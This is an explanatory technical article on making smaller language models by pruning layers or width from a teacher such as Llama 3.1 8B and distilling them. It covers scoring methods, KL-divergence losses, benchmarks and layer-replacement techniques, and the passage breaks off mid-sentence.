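# Distilling a large language model into a shallower or narrower student, and what happens to its reasoning

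## What are a shallower and a narrower student, and how is their reasoning tested?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Large models are slow and expensive to run, so developers often want a smaller model with most of the same abilities. They can train one from scratch, or they can cut away part of a large trained model and train the remainder to imitate the original. The original is called the teacher and the smaller model the student. In an early large-scale case, Sreenivas, Muralidharan and colleagues at the chip maker NVIDIA cut Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which has 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), into two students of about 4.5 billion each (*LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice*, 2024). Each student then trained on 94 billion tokens, compared with 15 trillion for the teacher.

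Depth reduction produces a shallower student by removing whole layers and leaving the rest at full size. Width reduction produces a narrower one by keeping every layer but shrinking the dimensions inside it. Both are forms of structured pruning, which removes whole layers, attention heads, neurons or channels. Developers could instead delete individual weights that seem unimportant, but this rarely makes a model faster in practice. Ding, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *From LLMs to LRMs* that models typically run faster on Nvidia's processors only when more than 90% of the weights are gone, while language models usually collapse once more than half are gone.

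### Inside a transformer layer

Llama 3.1 8B is a transformer, the standard architecture for language models. It turns each token into a vector, a list of 4,096 numbers. The length of this list is called the hidden size. The vector passes through 32 layers in order, and a final matrix then converts it into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary.

Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens. For every token, an attention head computes a query, a key and a value, compares the query with the keys of the tokens up to that point, and mixes their values in proportion to the match. In a word problem about 17 apples, a head might carry the 17 forward to the place where the model has to subtract from it. The second part, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, works on each token separately. Muralidharan, Sreenivas and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Language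 Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation*, write its basic form as

$$\mathrm{MLP}(X) = \delta(X W_1^T)\, W_2$$

where $W_1$ expands the vector to a larger inner size, $\delta$ is a non-linear function, and $W_2$ brings the result back down to the hidden size.

Neither part overwrites the vector. Each computes a result and adds it on, so that, leaving aside some rescaling, a layer does this to the vector $x$:

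$$x' = x + \mathrm{Attention}(x), \qquad x'' = x' + \mathrm{MLP}(x')$$

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. At any point it equals the token's starting vector plus the output of every layer so far, and whatever one layer adds stays available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it. They compare the stream's dimensions to memory or bandwidth, and expected that bandwidth to be in heavy demand because an MLP typically has about four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. In Llama 3.1 8B the ratio is 3.5.

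With the stream in view, the difference between the two cuts is easy to see. Taking out a layer removes one contribution from the sum, but the stream keeps its size, so the next layer can still use it as input. Taking out channels leaves all the layers in place and makes them communicate through a narrower stream. Ding and colleagues put this formally. For a text of $N$ tokens, the representations at layer $l$ form a matrix $H_l$ with $N$ rows and $d$ columns, where $d$ is the hidden size. Depth reduction keeps only a subset of the $L$ layers. Width reduction keeps $d' < d$ of the columns in each layer:

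$$H'_l = H_l[:, \mathcal{I}_l], \qquad |\mathcal{I}_l| = d'$$

Here $\mathcal{I}_l$ lists the columns that are kept. Width reduction usually also shrinks the MLP's inner size and sometimes reduces the number of attention heads.

### Why layers cost more time than width

Layer 17 takes the output of layer 16 as its input, so the hardware cannot start it until layer 16 finishes. Much more of the work within a layer can run in parallel. Multiplying a vector by a matrix with 14,336 columns requires 14,336 separate sums, and a graphics processor can compute many of them at once. Generating text makes this difference larger, because the model must finish one token before starting the next. A 500-token solution requires 16,000 sequential layer computations in a 32-layer model and 8,000 in a 16-layer model.

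Bian, Yan and Venkataraman (2025), in *Scaling Inference-Efficient Language Models*, measured how depth and width affect generation speed on a single A100 processor. With the hidden size fixed, the time to generate a text rose linearly with the number of layers. With the number of layers fixed, width affected the time only in larger models. Models with the same number of parameters differed in speed by a factor of up to 3.5, and the small MiniCPM-1B was slower than Qwen2.5-14B. Yehudai, Sanford and colleagues (2025), in *Depth-Width Tradeoffs for Transformers on Graph Tasks*, also say that extra width adds little delay on parallel hardware if there is enough memory.

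A formula in *Inference economics of language models* (2025) gives a rough sense of scale. When an operator may spread a model over as many processors as help, the shortest possible time per token grows in proportion to

$$n_{\text{layers}} \cdot d_{\text{model}}^{2/3}$$

where $d_{\text{model}}$ is the hidden size. Halving the layers therefore halves the time. Cutting the hidden size from 4,096 to 3,072 brings it down only to about 83% of the original.

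Comparing models of "the same size" therefore requires choosing what to hold equal. In *Nemotron-Flash*, Fu, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-style models from scratch with 6 to 30 layers and a range of widths. At an equal number of parameters, the deeper, thinner models were generally more accurate, though the gains levelled off. When they instead limited generation time to three seconds for a thousand tokens, models with 12 layers were the most accurate. They averaged accuracy over eight commonsense tests, so the results do not settle what happens in mathematics or code, and none of the models was a student cut from a larger one.

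### One model cut two ways

The two NVIDIA students have the same number of parameters, which is simple to calculate by hand. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on the teacher, lists 32 layers, a hidden size of 4,096, an MLP size of 14,336, and 32 attention heads that share 8 sets of keys and values. Each head has a dimension of 128.

The teacher's query and output attention matrices each have 4,096 × 4,096 entries. The key and value matrices are smaller, 4,096 × 1,024 each, because of the sharing. The four matrices hold 41.9 million parameters in total. Llama's MLP uses a variant called SwiGLU, which has three matrices instead of the basic form's two, so it holds 3 × 4,096 × 14,336, or 176.2 million, parameters. One layer has about 218 million parameters, four fifths of them in the MLP. Outside the layers, the model has one table to turn its 128,256 possible tokens into vectors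 and another to turn the last vector into logits.

| | Teacher | Shallower student | Narrower student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 32 | 16 | 32 |
| Hidden size | 4,096 | 4,096 | 3,072 |
| MLP size | 14,336 | 14,336 | 9,216 |
| Attention, per layer | 41.9M | 41.9M | 31.5M |
| MLP, per layer | 176.2M | 176.2M | 84.9M |
| Whole layer | 218.1M | 218.1M | 116.4M |
| All layers | 6.98B | 3.49B | 3.72B |
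| Token tables | 1.05B | 1.05B | 0.79B |
| Total | 8.03B | 4.54B | 4.51B |

The narrower student loses more than half of every MLP, because both sides of each MLP matrix shrink: three quarters of the hidden size times roughly two thirds of the MLP size leaves 48%. Its attention keeps all 32 heads and loses only a quarter. The totals agree to within 1%, though the shallower student has somewhat less in its layers, since it still carries the teacher's full token tables. (Sreenivas and colleagues list its parameters outside the tables as 3.5 billion in one place and 3.7 billion in another. The arithmetic supports 3.5.)

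### Distillation

A freshly cut model performs badly and needs recovery training, however carefully its makers chose the parts to remove. The usual method is distillation, which Hinton, Vinyals and Dean set out in its modern form in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). Ordinary training uses a single right answer as the target. Hinton and colleagues pointed out that the probabilities a trained network assigns to wrong answers also carry information. For example, a picture of a BMW has only a small chance of being mistaken for a garbage truck, but that is still far more likely than its being mistaken for a carrot. They trained the small network on the large one's full set of probabilities, which they called soft targets.

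The probabilities come from the logits $z_i$ by way of the softmax function:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

$T$ is the temperature, normally 1. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, and the teacher continues "The capital of Australia is" with Canberra at a probability of 0.70, Sydney at 0.25 and Oslo at 0.05. At a temperature of 2, these become 0.54, 0.32 and 0.14. Raising the temperature helps when the teacher is nearly certain. If two wrong answers have probabilities of one in a million and one in a billion, the ratio between them is informative, but at a temperature of 1 it has almost no influence on training. Hinton and colleagues raised the temperature for both networks during training and set the student's back to 1 afterwards. A higher temperature also shrinks the training signal from the soft targets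 by a factor of $T^2$, so they multiplied that signal by $T^2$ whenever they combined soft targets with the true labels.

To measure how far a student is from its teacher, Sreenivas and colleagues used the forward Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. With $p$ for the teacher's probabilities and $q$ for the student's,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

It is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise. Take two students, A and B, that give Canberra the same probability and differ only in the wrong answers:

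| | Canberra | Sydney | Oslo | Loss with Canberra as the only target | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | | |
| Student A | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.51 | 0.028 |
| Student B | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.247 |

For student A the sum is 0.70 ln(0.70/0.60) + 0.25 ln(0.25/0.30) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.10), or 0.1079 − 0.0456 − 0.0347, which is about 0.028. Ordinary training gives A and B the same loss, −ln 0.60. The KL divergence is about nine times larger for B, which gives Oslo a higher probability than Sydney.

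The two losses can change the same logit in opposite directions. At a temperature of 1, the gradient of the distillation loss with respect to a logit is $q_i - p_i$. For Sydney in student B, that is 0.10 − 0.25 = −0.15, so training raises Sydney's logit. If Canberra is the only target, the gradient is 0.10 − 0 = 0.10, so training lowers Sydney's logit.

The divergence is called "forward" because the teacher's probabilities come first and serve as the weights. The loss therefore penalizes a student most for giving a low probability to a token that the teacher rates as likely. If a student gave Sydney a probability of 0.01, that one term would add 0.80 to the loss. Hinton and colleagues instead used cross-entropy, which differs from this KL divergence only by an amount that depends on the teacher alone, so the student learns the same thing from either.

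For a whole text, the loss is the average over all token positions. Each position has 128,256 probabilities in the Llama students, compared with three in the example. Training on this loss is called logit distillation. Sreenivas and colleagues used it alone, without the ordinary loss on the true next token, whereas Hinton and colleagues had found that a small share of true labels improved the result.

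The 2015 experiments are now historical and used small networks, but one of them compares two widths at the same depth. On MNIST, a standard handwritten-digit dataset, a network with two layers of 1,200 units made 67 errors on the test images. A network with two layers of 800 units made 146 errors after ordinary training and 74 when also trained to match the larger network's soft targets at a temperature of 20. In another trial, Hinton and colleagues withheld every image of a 3 from the student's training. The student misclassified 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test. After they adjusted one number to correct the student's bias against answering "3", it misclassified 14. The student had learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities the teacher assigned to "3" on images of other digits.

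### Matching probabilities or copying text

A student can also learn from text that its teacher wrote. In *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, Kim and Rush (2016) distinguished two ways to distill a machine translation model. In word-level distillation, the student matches the teacher's probabilities at each word. In sequence-level distillation, the teacher translates the training set and the student trains on those translations as ordinary data. *KD4MT* (2026), a survey of distillation for translation, uses the same division and classes the sequence-level method as a form of data augmentation.

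Text takes up much less space than probabilities. It stores one token per position, while the full distribution for a Llama model has 128,256 numbers. NVIDIA's *How to Prune and Distill Llama-3.1 8B* says that matching probabilities needs special support in the training software because the logits take up so much space. But text leaves out the soft targets. If the teacher writes "Canberra", the student is trained only on that word, and not on the 0.25 probability the teacher gave to Sydney. A solution written by the teacher does contain the intermediate steps, which ordinary text may lack. Some developers use both methods. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) used text alone. The unpruned model answered a set of prompts, and its pruned version was trained on those responses.

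### The tests

Researchers compare students mostly on public sets of questions. Eight of them matter here.

| Test | Task | Scoring |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam-style questions in 57 subjects | Four fixed options |
| WinoGrande | Choosing the word that makes sense in a sentence with a gap | Two fixed options |
| PopQA | Short factual questions about people, places and works | Written answer |
| GSM8K | School arithmetic in words, several steps each | Written solution, final number checked |
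| MATH-500 | 500 problems from mathematics competitions | Written solution, final answer checked |
| AIME | Problems from a hard American competition, usually the 30 of 2024 | Written solution, whole-number answer checked |
| HumanEval | Completing a Python function from its description | Program run against tests |
| MBPP | Short, mostly basic Python exercises | Program run against tests |

On multiple-choice tests, the model usually writes nothing. The scoring program supplies the question with each option and records the option to which the model assigns the highest probability. Suppose that after an MMLU question a model gives the letter A a probability of 0.10, B 0.15, C 0.05 and D 0.08, and spreads the remaining 0.62 over tokens that aren't valid answers. The program records B, and if B is right the model gets full marks. For options several words long, the program adds up the logarithms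 of the token probabilities, in some tests with a correction for length. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) introduced MMLU, which has 14,079 test questions. Each has four options, so random guessing would score 25%, the baseline used in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023). On WinoGrande, random guessing would score 50%.

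Testing a model on solutions it generates takes much more work, because the model must run again on the lengthening text for each new token until the solution is complete. On GSM8K, the checker then compares the final number with the correct one. For code, it runs the program and gives no credit if the function fails any test. Papers usually report code results as pass@1, the share of problems that a single attempt solves. Sreenivas and colleagues averaged pass@1 over 20 attempts per problem on HumanEval. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ add tests to each problem to catch programs that work only in the easy cases.

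All the mathematics and code benchmarks in the table require the model to generate a solution, while MMLU and WinoGrande do not, so MMLU and GSM8K differ in scoring as well as subject. PopQA is useful here because it tests factual knowledge but still requires a written answer. Researchers also disagree about which benchmarks test reasoning. Shrestha and colleagues count HumanEval+ as a reasoning task, along with GSM8K. Ding and colleagues class HumanEval as generation, along with PopQA, and reserve "reasoning" for harder sets such as MATH-500 and AIME, on which they test a model that writes long reasoning traces before it answers.

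### Retention

Scores on different tests are hard to compare directly, so researchers often divide. Ding and colleagues define retention as the pruned model's performance over the original's:

$$\text{retention} = \frac{\mathrm{Perf}(M')}{\mathrm{Perf}(M)}$$

where $M$ is the unpruned model and $M'$ the pruned one. The shallower Llama student scored 58.7 on MMLU in the 2024 tests and the teacher 65.3, a retention of 90%. The ratio takes no account of guessing: a model that picked options at random would still retain 38% on MMLU, and next to nothing on GSM8K.

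Ding and colleagues report retention alongside a compression ratio, the fraction of parameters removed, which is about 44% for both Llama students. Other researchers report the fraction of layers removed, which is 50% for the shallower student. A "50%" cut in one paper may therefore remove fewer parameters than a "50%" cut in another.

The choice of baseline matters more. Sreenivas and colleagues report that the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which has not been trained to follow instructions, scores 48.6 on GSM8K with five solved examples in the prompt. They report 83.8 for the instruction-tuned version without examples, and Shrestha and colleagues measured 79.3 for that version in their own set-up. A student that scored 40 would retain 82% of the base model's score and 48% of the tuned model's 83.8.

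## How is a student cut out of its teacher and trained?

Both Llama students were made with a recipe called Minitron. Muralidharan and colleagues developed it in 2024 on NVIDIA's own Nemotron-4 15B, which they cut to about 8 and 4 billion parameters. Sreenivas and colleagues then adapted it to models whose training data NVIDIA did not have. For either kind of student, the developer first runs a small set of texts, the calibration data, through the teacher to score the importance of every layer, head, neuron or channel. The developer then removes the lowest-scoring parts and trains what remains to imitate the teacher.

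Some earlier methods computed scores from gradients, which measure how much the loss would change if a weight changed. Muralidharan and colleagues considered that too much computation for large models, so their scores need only forward passes, which just run the model on text. They used 1,024 calibration samples. NVIDIA's *Pruning* guide puts the time for Llama 3.1 8B at about 30 minutes on one H100 processor. At the guide's sample length of 8,192 tokens, the calibration data contain 8.4 million tokens, less than a ten-thousandth of the 94 billion on which each Llama student then trained.

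### Scoring the layers

The cheapest score for a layer is its block influence:

$$\mathrm{BI} = 1 - \operatorname{mean}_t\, \cos(a_t, b_t), \qquad \cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{|a|\,|b|}$$

Here $a_t$ is the vector for token $t$ as it enters the layer, and $b_t$ is the same token's vector as it leaves. The cosine similarity of the two is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The mean runs over all the tokens in the calibration texts. A layer that barely changes the vector's direction has a block influence near zero and is an early candidate for removal.

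Suppose the hidden size is 2 and a token enters a layer as (3, 4), a vector of length 5. Three possible layers would score as follows:

| Layer | Adds | Output | Block influence | Output length ÷ input length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (4, 4) | 0.010 | 1.13 |
| B | (−4, 3) | (−1, 7) | 0.293 | 1.41 |
| C | (3, 4) | (6, 8) | 0 | 2.00 |

Layer C doubles the vector's length without changing its direction, so block influence ranks it as the least important of the three. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Streamlining Redundant Layers to Compress Large Language Models*, defend ignoring length. Vectors in the residual stream tend to grow with depth, so dot products make late layers look redundant and Euclidean distances do the same to early ones. Liu, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Ministral 3*, Mistral AI's report on a family of pruned models, instead rank layers by the ratio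 in the last column of the table, which makes layer C the first to keep. They call this ratio a simple and strong proxy for importance but give no figures comparing it with block influence.

A more direct test is to remove a layer and measure how much worse the model predicts text. The usual measure is perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. The test requires a separate run for each layer, while a single pass gives the block influence of every layer. When Muralidharan and colleagues removed the 16 lowest-ranked of Nemotron's 32 layers, ranking by perplexity produced a slightly better student than ranking by block influence, with a loss of 2.155 compared with 2.177 after 1.8 billion tokens of recovery training. Chen and colleagues object that the layers chosen by perplexity change with the calibration texts. In their experiments, cosine similarity led to the same choice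 of layers whichever pretraining data they used.

### Why one block came out of Llama 3.1 8B

Sreenivas and colleagues also tested accuracy on a benchmark after the cut, and the results changed their choice of layers. They had to remove 16 of Llama's 32 layers. They could rank the layers individually and drop the lowest-ranked 16, wherever they were, or drop one of the 17 possible runs of 16 consecutive layers. Dropping the scattered layers gave a lower loss on held-out text, but the resulting model scored 0.5 on WinoGrande, which is chance. Dropping layers 16 to 31 gave a score of 0.595, and the gap persisted during distillation, so they removed that block. NVIDIA's guide counts layers from 1, so the student kept layers 1 to 15 and layer 32. That fits their finding that removing layers at the beginning or end of the model raised the loss most.

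Each individual score measures the effect of removing one layer while the other 31 stay in place, so if two layers do similar work, each looks dispensable. Scoring a whole run of layers measures the effect of removing them together. This doesn't explain why the scattered cut had the lower loss and still failed WinoGrande. Sreenivas and colleagues offer no explanation either, so the case for removing a contiguous block rests on the measurement. Even removing the best block left the model's score much closer to chance than to the teacher's 0.773. WinoGrande also requires no written solution, so the layers were chosen without checking whether the model could still work through a problem.

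Cosine similarity seems to do better on whole runs of layers. Chen and colleagues compare the vector entering the first layer of a run with the vector leaving the last, and remove the run with the highest similarity. In *ReplaceMe*, Shopkhoev, Ali and colleagues (2025) checked a similar rule against an exhaustive search and found that it consistently picked the best run or one close to it. Block influence is still the automatic option in NVIDIA's guide, and a user who wants to remove the same block as Sreenivas and colleagues has to list its 16 layers by hand.

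### Scoring and trimming the width

Width reduction needs scores for smaller parts. Muralidharan and colleagues take them from the size of each part's activations, the numbers it produces when the model reads the calibration data:

$$F_{\text{head}}^{(i)} = \sum_{B,S} \left\| \mathrm{Attn}(XW^{Q,i}, XW^{K,i}, XW^{V,i}) \right\|_2$$

$$F_{\text{neuron}}^{(i)} = \sum_{B,S} X (W_1^i)^{\top}, \qquad F_{\text{channel}}^{(i)} = \sum_{B,S} \mathrm{LN}(X)_i$$

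A head's score is the length of its output vector. A neuron's score is the value it computes from its row $W_1^i$ of the first MLP matrix. A channel's score is its value in the stream after layer normalisation (LN), the rescaling before attention and the MLP.

The sums run over the texts in the batch, $B$, and the tokens in each text, $S$, but plain addition works badly because positive and negative values cancel. A neuron with the values 2, −2, 2 and −2 on four tokens would score zero. Muralidharan and colleagues therefore average the absolute values over the tokens of a text, which gives this neuron a 2. They then combine the averages from different texts with an L2 norm, the square root of the sum of squares. A neuron that averages 2 on each of two texts scores 2.83, and one that averages 4 on the first and 0 on the second scores 4, so the method favours parts that are highly active on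 some texts. Immediately after the cut, the loss was 7.18 with this combination and 8.73 with L2 norms for both steps.

A channel has to be removed from all layers at once, because every layer adds its output to the same stream. The developer therefore sums each channel's scores over the layers and ranks the channels once for the whole network.

Trimming then means deleting rows and columns from the model's matrices. In the MLP formula given earlier, $W_1$ and $W_2$ each have one row per neuron and one column per channel. Making the narrower Llama student meant deleting the rows for the 5,120 lowest-ranked of 14,336 neurons, and the columns for 1,024 of 4,096 channels, from both matrices. Llama's third MLP matrix, the attention matrices, the normalisation parameters and the token tables lose the same channels.

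Deleting a neuron removes one term from an MLP's output without changing what the other neurons in that MLP compute, whereas deleting a channel removes an input from every neuron and head in the model, which does more harm at first. When Muralidharan and colleagues cut Nemotron-4 15B to about 8 billion parameters by removing only heads and neurons, the KL divergence from the teacher was 5.07. When they also removed channels, it was 6.33. After 1.8 billion tokens of training, however, the student with fewer channels was closer to the teacher, with a divergence of 0.37 compared with 0.42 for the other student.

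Because of such reversals, they did not trust scores taken straight after a cut. For the 8B student, they listed 15 workable combinations of layers, heads, MLP size and hidden size, and trained each for 400 steps. The ranking kept changing for about the first 300 steps. Sreenivas and colleagues skipped the search and based their dimensions on the earlier results. They also kept all the attention heads, because removing only neurons and channels gave better accuracy. When the 2024 recipe removes heads, it adjusts some of the remaining ones by their difference from the deleted ones, to preserve part of what would be lost.

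Later developers changed individual steps. To reduce the hidden size, Liu and colleagues use principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. They rotate the whole stream so that the leading new channels hold as much of the variation as possible, then keep those channels. Each one is therefore a mixture of old channels. They score each neuron by the product of the two values that SwiGLU multiplies, which is the input to the last MLP matrix. *Nemotron-H* (2025) describes how NVIDIA cut a 56-billion-parameter model to 47 billion by combining Minitron's scores with a broader architecture search.

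### Correcting the teacher

Distillation normally uses the teacher's training data. Meta's data for Llama 3.1 are private, and Sreenivas and colleagues found that the model was a less effective teacher on NVIDIA's data. They suspected that this was because particular tokens occur at different frequencies in the two datasets. Before distillation, they therefore trained the teacher on about 100 billion tokens of the new data at a low learning rate, a step they call teacher correction. In their main test, on Mistral NeMo 12B and its 8B student, correction lowered the validation loss by more than 6%.

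Correction changed the teacher's own abilities little. Mistral NeMo's score rose from 42.6 to 47.9 on MBPP and fell from 56.4 to 55.7 on GSM8K. Correcting the teacher during distillation, so that the student learns from a teacher that is still adapting, worked about as well as correcting it first. However, correction adds a lot of training. The 94 billion tokens usually reported for a Llama student exclude the roughly 100 billion used to correct its teacher, although one corrected teacher can serve several students.

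### Choosing the distillation loss

Muralidharan and colleagues compared several ways to measure the distance between student and teacher on an earlier 8B Nemotron model. Forward KL divergence alone gave a loss of 2.107. Adding the ordinary loss on the true next token raised it to 2.117. Other distances, each combined with the ordinary loss, did even worse, at 2.134 for cosine similarity, 2.140 for reverse KL and 2.144 for squared error.

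Reverse KL weights each term by the student's probability instead of the teacher's. In the Australian example, suppose the teacher gives Canberra 0.70, Sydney 0.25 and Oslo 0.05, while the student gives them 0.94, 0.01 and 0.05. The forward divergence is 0.60 and the reverse is 0.24, because Sydney's term has a weight of only 0.01 in the reverse version. A Nemotron student with half its layers removed reached a loss of 2.155 when trained with forward KL and 2.665 with reverse KL, a much larger difference than in the first comparison.

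They also tested temperatures from 0.1 to 3 and found that 1 worked best. Hinton and colleagues had raised the temperature because image classifiers often put nearly all the probability on one class, whereas a language model's probabilities are already more spread out. Keeping only the teacher's 100 most likely tokens, or fewer, made the student considerably worse, while keeping more than 100 neither hurt nor helped.

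Later work supports using forward KL alone. Liu and colleagues found that it worked better than any weighted mix of distillation and next-token prediction they tried, and NVIDIA used it again for the model in *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025).

Muralidharan and colleagues trained a set of 4B models with equal computing power, which shows the effect of distillation itself. Distillation runs the teacher as well as the student, so distilling on 100 billion tokens uses as much computing power as ordinary training on 150 billion. HellaSwag is a multiple-choice test of picking the most sensible ending to a passage.

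| Route to the 4B model | Tokens | HellaSwag | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights, ordinary training | 150B | 46.22 | 24.36 |
| Cut from 15B, ordinary training | 150B | 50.85 | 24.57 |
| Cut from 15B, distillation | 100B | 51.04 | 37.81 |
| Cut from 15B to 8B to 4B, distillation | 100B | 52.04 | 42.45 |

Distillation added 13 points to the pruned model's score on MMLU and 0.2 points on HellaSwag. The two models with ordinary training both scored at chance on MMLU, so the comparison shows that distillation raised the student above chance within this training budget. It is weaker evidence of how the methods would compare after longer training.

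### Matching the layers inside

A student can also learn to imitate the teacher's intermediate states, the vectors that pass between layers. Muralidharan and colleagues recommend this when the cut removes a large share of the teacher's layers, and recommend training on logits alone otherwise. If the two models have different hidden sizes, the student learns an extra matrix that converts its vectors to the teacher's size. A weighting factor keeps the loss on intermediate states as large as the loss on logits.

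A 16-layer student has no exact counterpart for each of the teacher's 32 layers, so the developer has to choose which layers to match. The best choice matched the student's layer 13 with the teacher's layer 29 (counting from 0), each the third from the end. Matching these layers and the token embeddings (the vectors that enter the first layer) lowered the loss from 2.155 to 2.141. Matching the student's last layer with the teacher's layer 15 raised it to 2.240. Matching made no useful difference for the 8B student cut mainly in width, which scored 58.0 on MMLU with it and 58.3 without it after 18.9 billion tokens.

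Sreenivas and colleagues did not follow the advice for their shallower Llama student, which they trained on logits alone despite halving its depth. Better training might have narrowed the gap between it and the more widely used width-pruned student, but an improvement of 0.014 in loss gives little reason to expect a large change.

### Which teacher to imitate

The teacher need not be the model that supplied the weights. Liu and colleagues tried training their 14B student with a much stronger teacher, Mistral Medium 3, but the student did better with Mistral Small 3.1, the 24B model they had cut it from. Researchers use the term "capacity gap" for the point beyond which a stronger teacher no longer makes a better student. The stronger teacher did help in later training on instructions.

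They also compared versions of the same parent as teachers for their 3B student. The instruction-tuned version produced clearly better results than the base version in mathematics and code, but the difference was negligible on MMLU and TriviaQA, a test of factual recall. The choice of teacher can therefore change a student's reasoning scores with little effect on its knowledge scores. The mix of training data seems to matter less, at least within the range NVIDIA tested for Nemotron Nano 2. After training on about 6 billion tokens, average accuracy in mathematics was 58.5 with 70% reasoning data and 30% pretraining data, and about one point lower with either 50% or 90% reasoning data.

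### Cutting in stages

The best model in the 4B table was cut twice and distilled after each cut. It scored 4.6 points higher on MMLU than the model cut in one step. The two models' training budgets appear to be equal only for the final run, since the intermediate 8B model also had to be distilled. A developer who wants both sizes would need to train the 8B model anyway, so cutting in two steps would add no extra training.

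Muralidharan and colleagues also removed 16 layers one at a time, with 1.8 billion tokens of distillation after each. This worked worse than removing all 16 at once and distilling in a single run on the same total, about 30 billion tokens, even when they raised the budget for the gradual method to 86.4 billion. Recomputing the importance scores after each partial cut, without any training between cuts, brought no lasting gain either, as one, two and four rounds all ended at a loss of 1.92.

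Few stages and long training after each probably distinguish the successful version, though no experiment varied the two separately. Later work supports cutting in stages when the reduction is large. *Pruning and Distilling Mixture-of-Experts into Dense Language Models* (2026) reports cutting Qwen3-32B to about 3.5 billion parameters. The best single cut left a perplexity of 15,300, as if the model were choosing evenly among 15,300 tokens at every step. Cutting in stages raised average accuracy by up to 6.9 points over a single cut, with only 0.3 billion tokens of training for each approach. *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation* (2026) proposes making large cuts first and smaller ones as the model approaches its target size.

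Liu and colleagues at Mistral AI made a family of three students in stages. They cut the 24B parent to 14B and trained the result, then cut that model to 8B and trained it, and repeated the process for 3B. The three students have 40, 34 and 26 layers and hidden sizes of 5,120, 4,096 and 3,072, so the later cuts reduced depth and width together. For Nemotron Nano 2, NVIDIA reduced depth and width separately. It cut a 12B reasoning model to 56 layers and distilled it on about 60 billion tokens, then narrowed it to 9B and distilled it on about 76 billion more.

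Developers disagree about why shrinking a model in stages helps. *Mi:dm 2.0 Korea-centric Bilingual Language Models* (2026) justifies two rounds of width reduction by citing the capacity gap between a large teacher and a small student. But when Muralidharan and colleagues trained their final 4B student, the original 15B model was a better teacher than the intermediate 8B model. Liu and colleagues likewise kept the 24B parent as the teacher at every size. In these cases the intermediate model provided better starting weights, and the student didn't need an easier teacher.

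### Replacing a run of layers

All the methods so far retrain the whole student. A cheaper approach freezes the weights inherited from the teacher and trains only a small addition. Chen and colleagues did this for depth with a method called LLM-Streamline. They use 500 samples to find the most redundant run of layers. They then pass 30,000 samples through the teacher and store each vector as it enters the run and as it leaves. A small network learns to turn the first into the second by minimising the mean squared error:

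$$\min_h \; \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{MSE}\left(h(x^{(\ell)}),\, x^{(\ell+n)}\right)\right]$$

where $x^{(\ell)}$ is the vector entering the run, $n$ is the number of layers removed and $h$ is the replacement. It can be an MLP or a single transformer layer that starts from the weights of the first removed layer. Since the vectors are already in storage, the large model need not be in memory while $h$ trains.

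On Llama 2 7B with about a quarter of its parameters removed, deleting the run of layers kept 89.4% of the original accuracy over twelve multiple-choice tests, and the MLP replacement raised this to 93.1%. Chen and colleagues also compared their method with LoRA, which trains small matrices added to the frozen weights throughout the model. For this comparison, they also gave the replacement some ordinary language-model training. A replacement layer reached an average accuracy of 46.7, compared with 44.5 for LoRA, while using half the memory and a tenth of the samples. They suggest that imitating the missing layers in one place is easier than redistributing their function over all the others. *Thinking at the Right Size* (2026) describes a recent version for Qwen3-4B that uses 80% of its training budget to match vectors and 20% to predict text.

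ReplaceMe goes further and replaces the run with a single matrix. Let $Y$ be the stream after attention in the last layer before the run, $M$ the output of that layer's MLP, and $L$ the stream at the end of the run. Without the run, the stream would be $M + Y$. Shopkhoev and colleagues look for a matrix $T$ that brings $MT + Y$ as close as possible to $L$. With squared error as the measure, the answer has a closed form:

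$$T^* = (M^{\top}M)^{-1} M^{\top}(L - Y)$$

The developer can then merge $T$ into the model by replacing $W_2$, the last matrix in the MLP, with $W_2T$. The two have the same shape, so the student gains no parameters. If $T$ is the identity matrix, this is the same as plain deletion. Fitting $T$ for cosine similarity requires numerical optimisation, but it kept 92.5% of Llama 2 7B's accuracy over ten multiple-choice tests at 25% compression, compared with 89.9% for the closed-form fit. Heavier cuts still needed retraining.

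A matrix like $T$ or an MLP acts on each token's vector separately, so neither can replace the attention in the removed layers, which carries information between tokens. Only the version of LLM-Streamline that uses a transformer layer as the replacement restores some of that attention.

### Narrowing the model with learned projections

For width, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *A Token is Worth over 1,000 Tokens*, introduced Low-Rank Clone, or LRC. They keep every layer, head and neuron of the teacher and reduce only the hidden size. Each student matrix is the product of a frozen teacher matrix and a learned projection:

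$$W^{S} = W^{T}\, W^{p}$$

If the teacher's hidden size is $D$ and the student's is $D'$, then $W^p$ has $D$ rows and $D'$ columns. He, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning-preserved Efficient Distillation of Large Language Models via Activation-aware Initialization*, write the same idea as a detour through the teacher. For the attention part of a layer,

$$H' = X' + \mathrm{Attention}\big(\mathrm{Norm}(X')\,O\big)\,Q$$

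The projection $O$ widens the student's narrow vector $X'$ to the teacher's size. The teacher's unchanged attention processes the widened vector, and a second projection, $Q$, narrows the result back to the student's size. The MLP has its own pair of projections. After training, the developer multiplies the projections into the frozen matrices, which leaves an ordinary narrow transformer.

Minitron's trimming is a special case. With three channels, of which the developer keeps the first and third, the projection is

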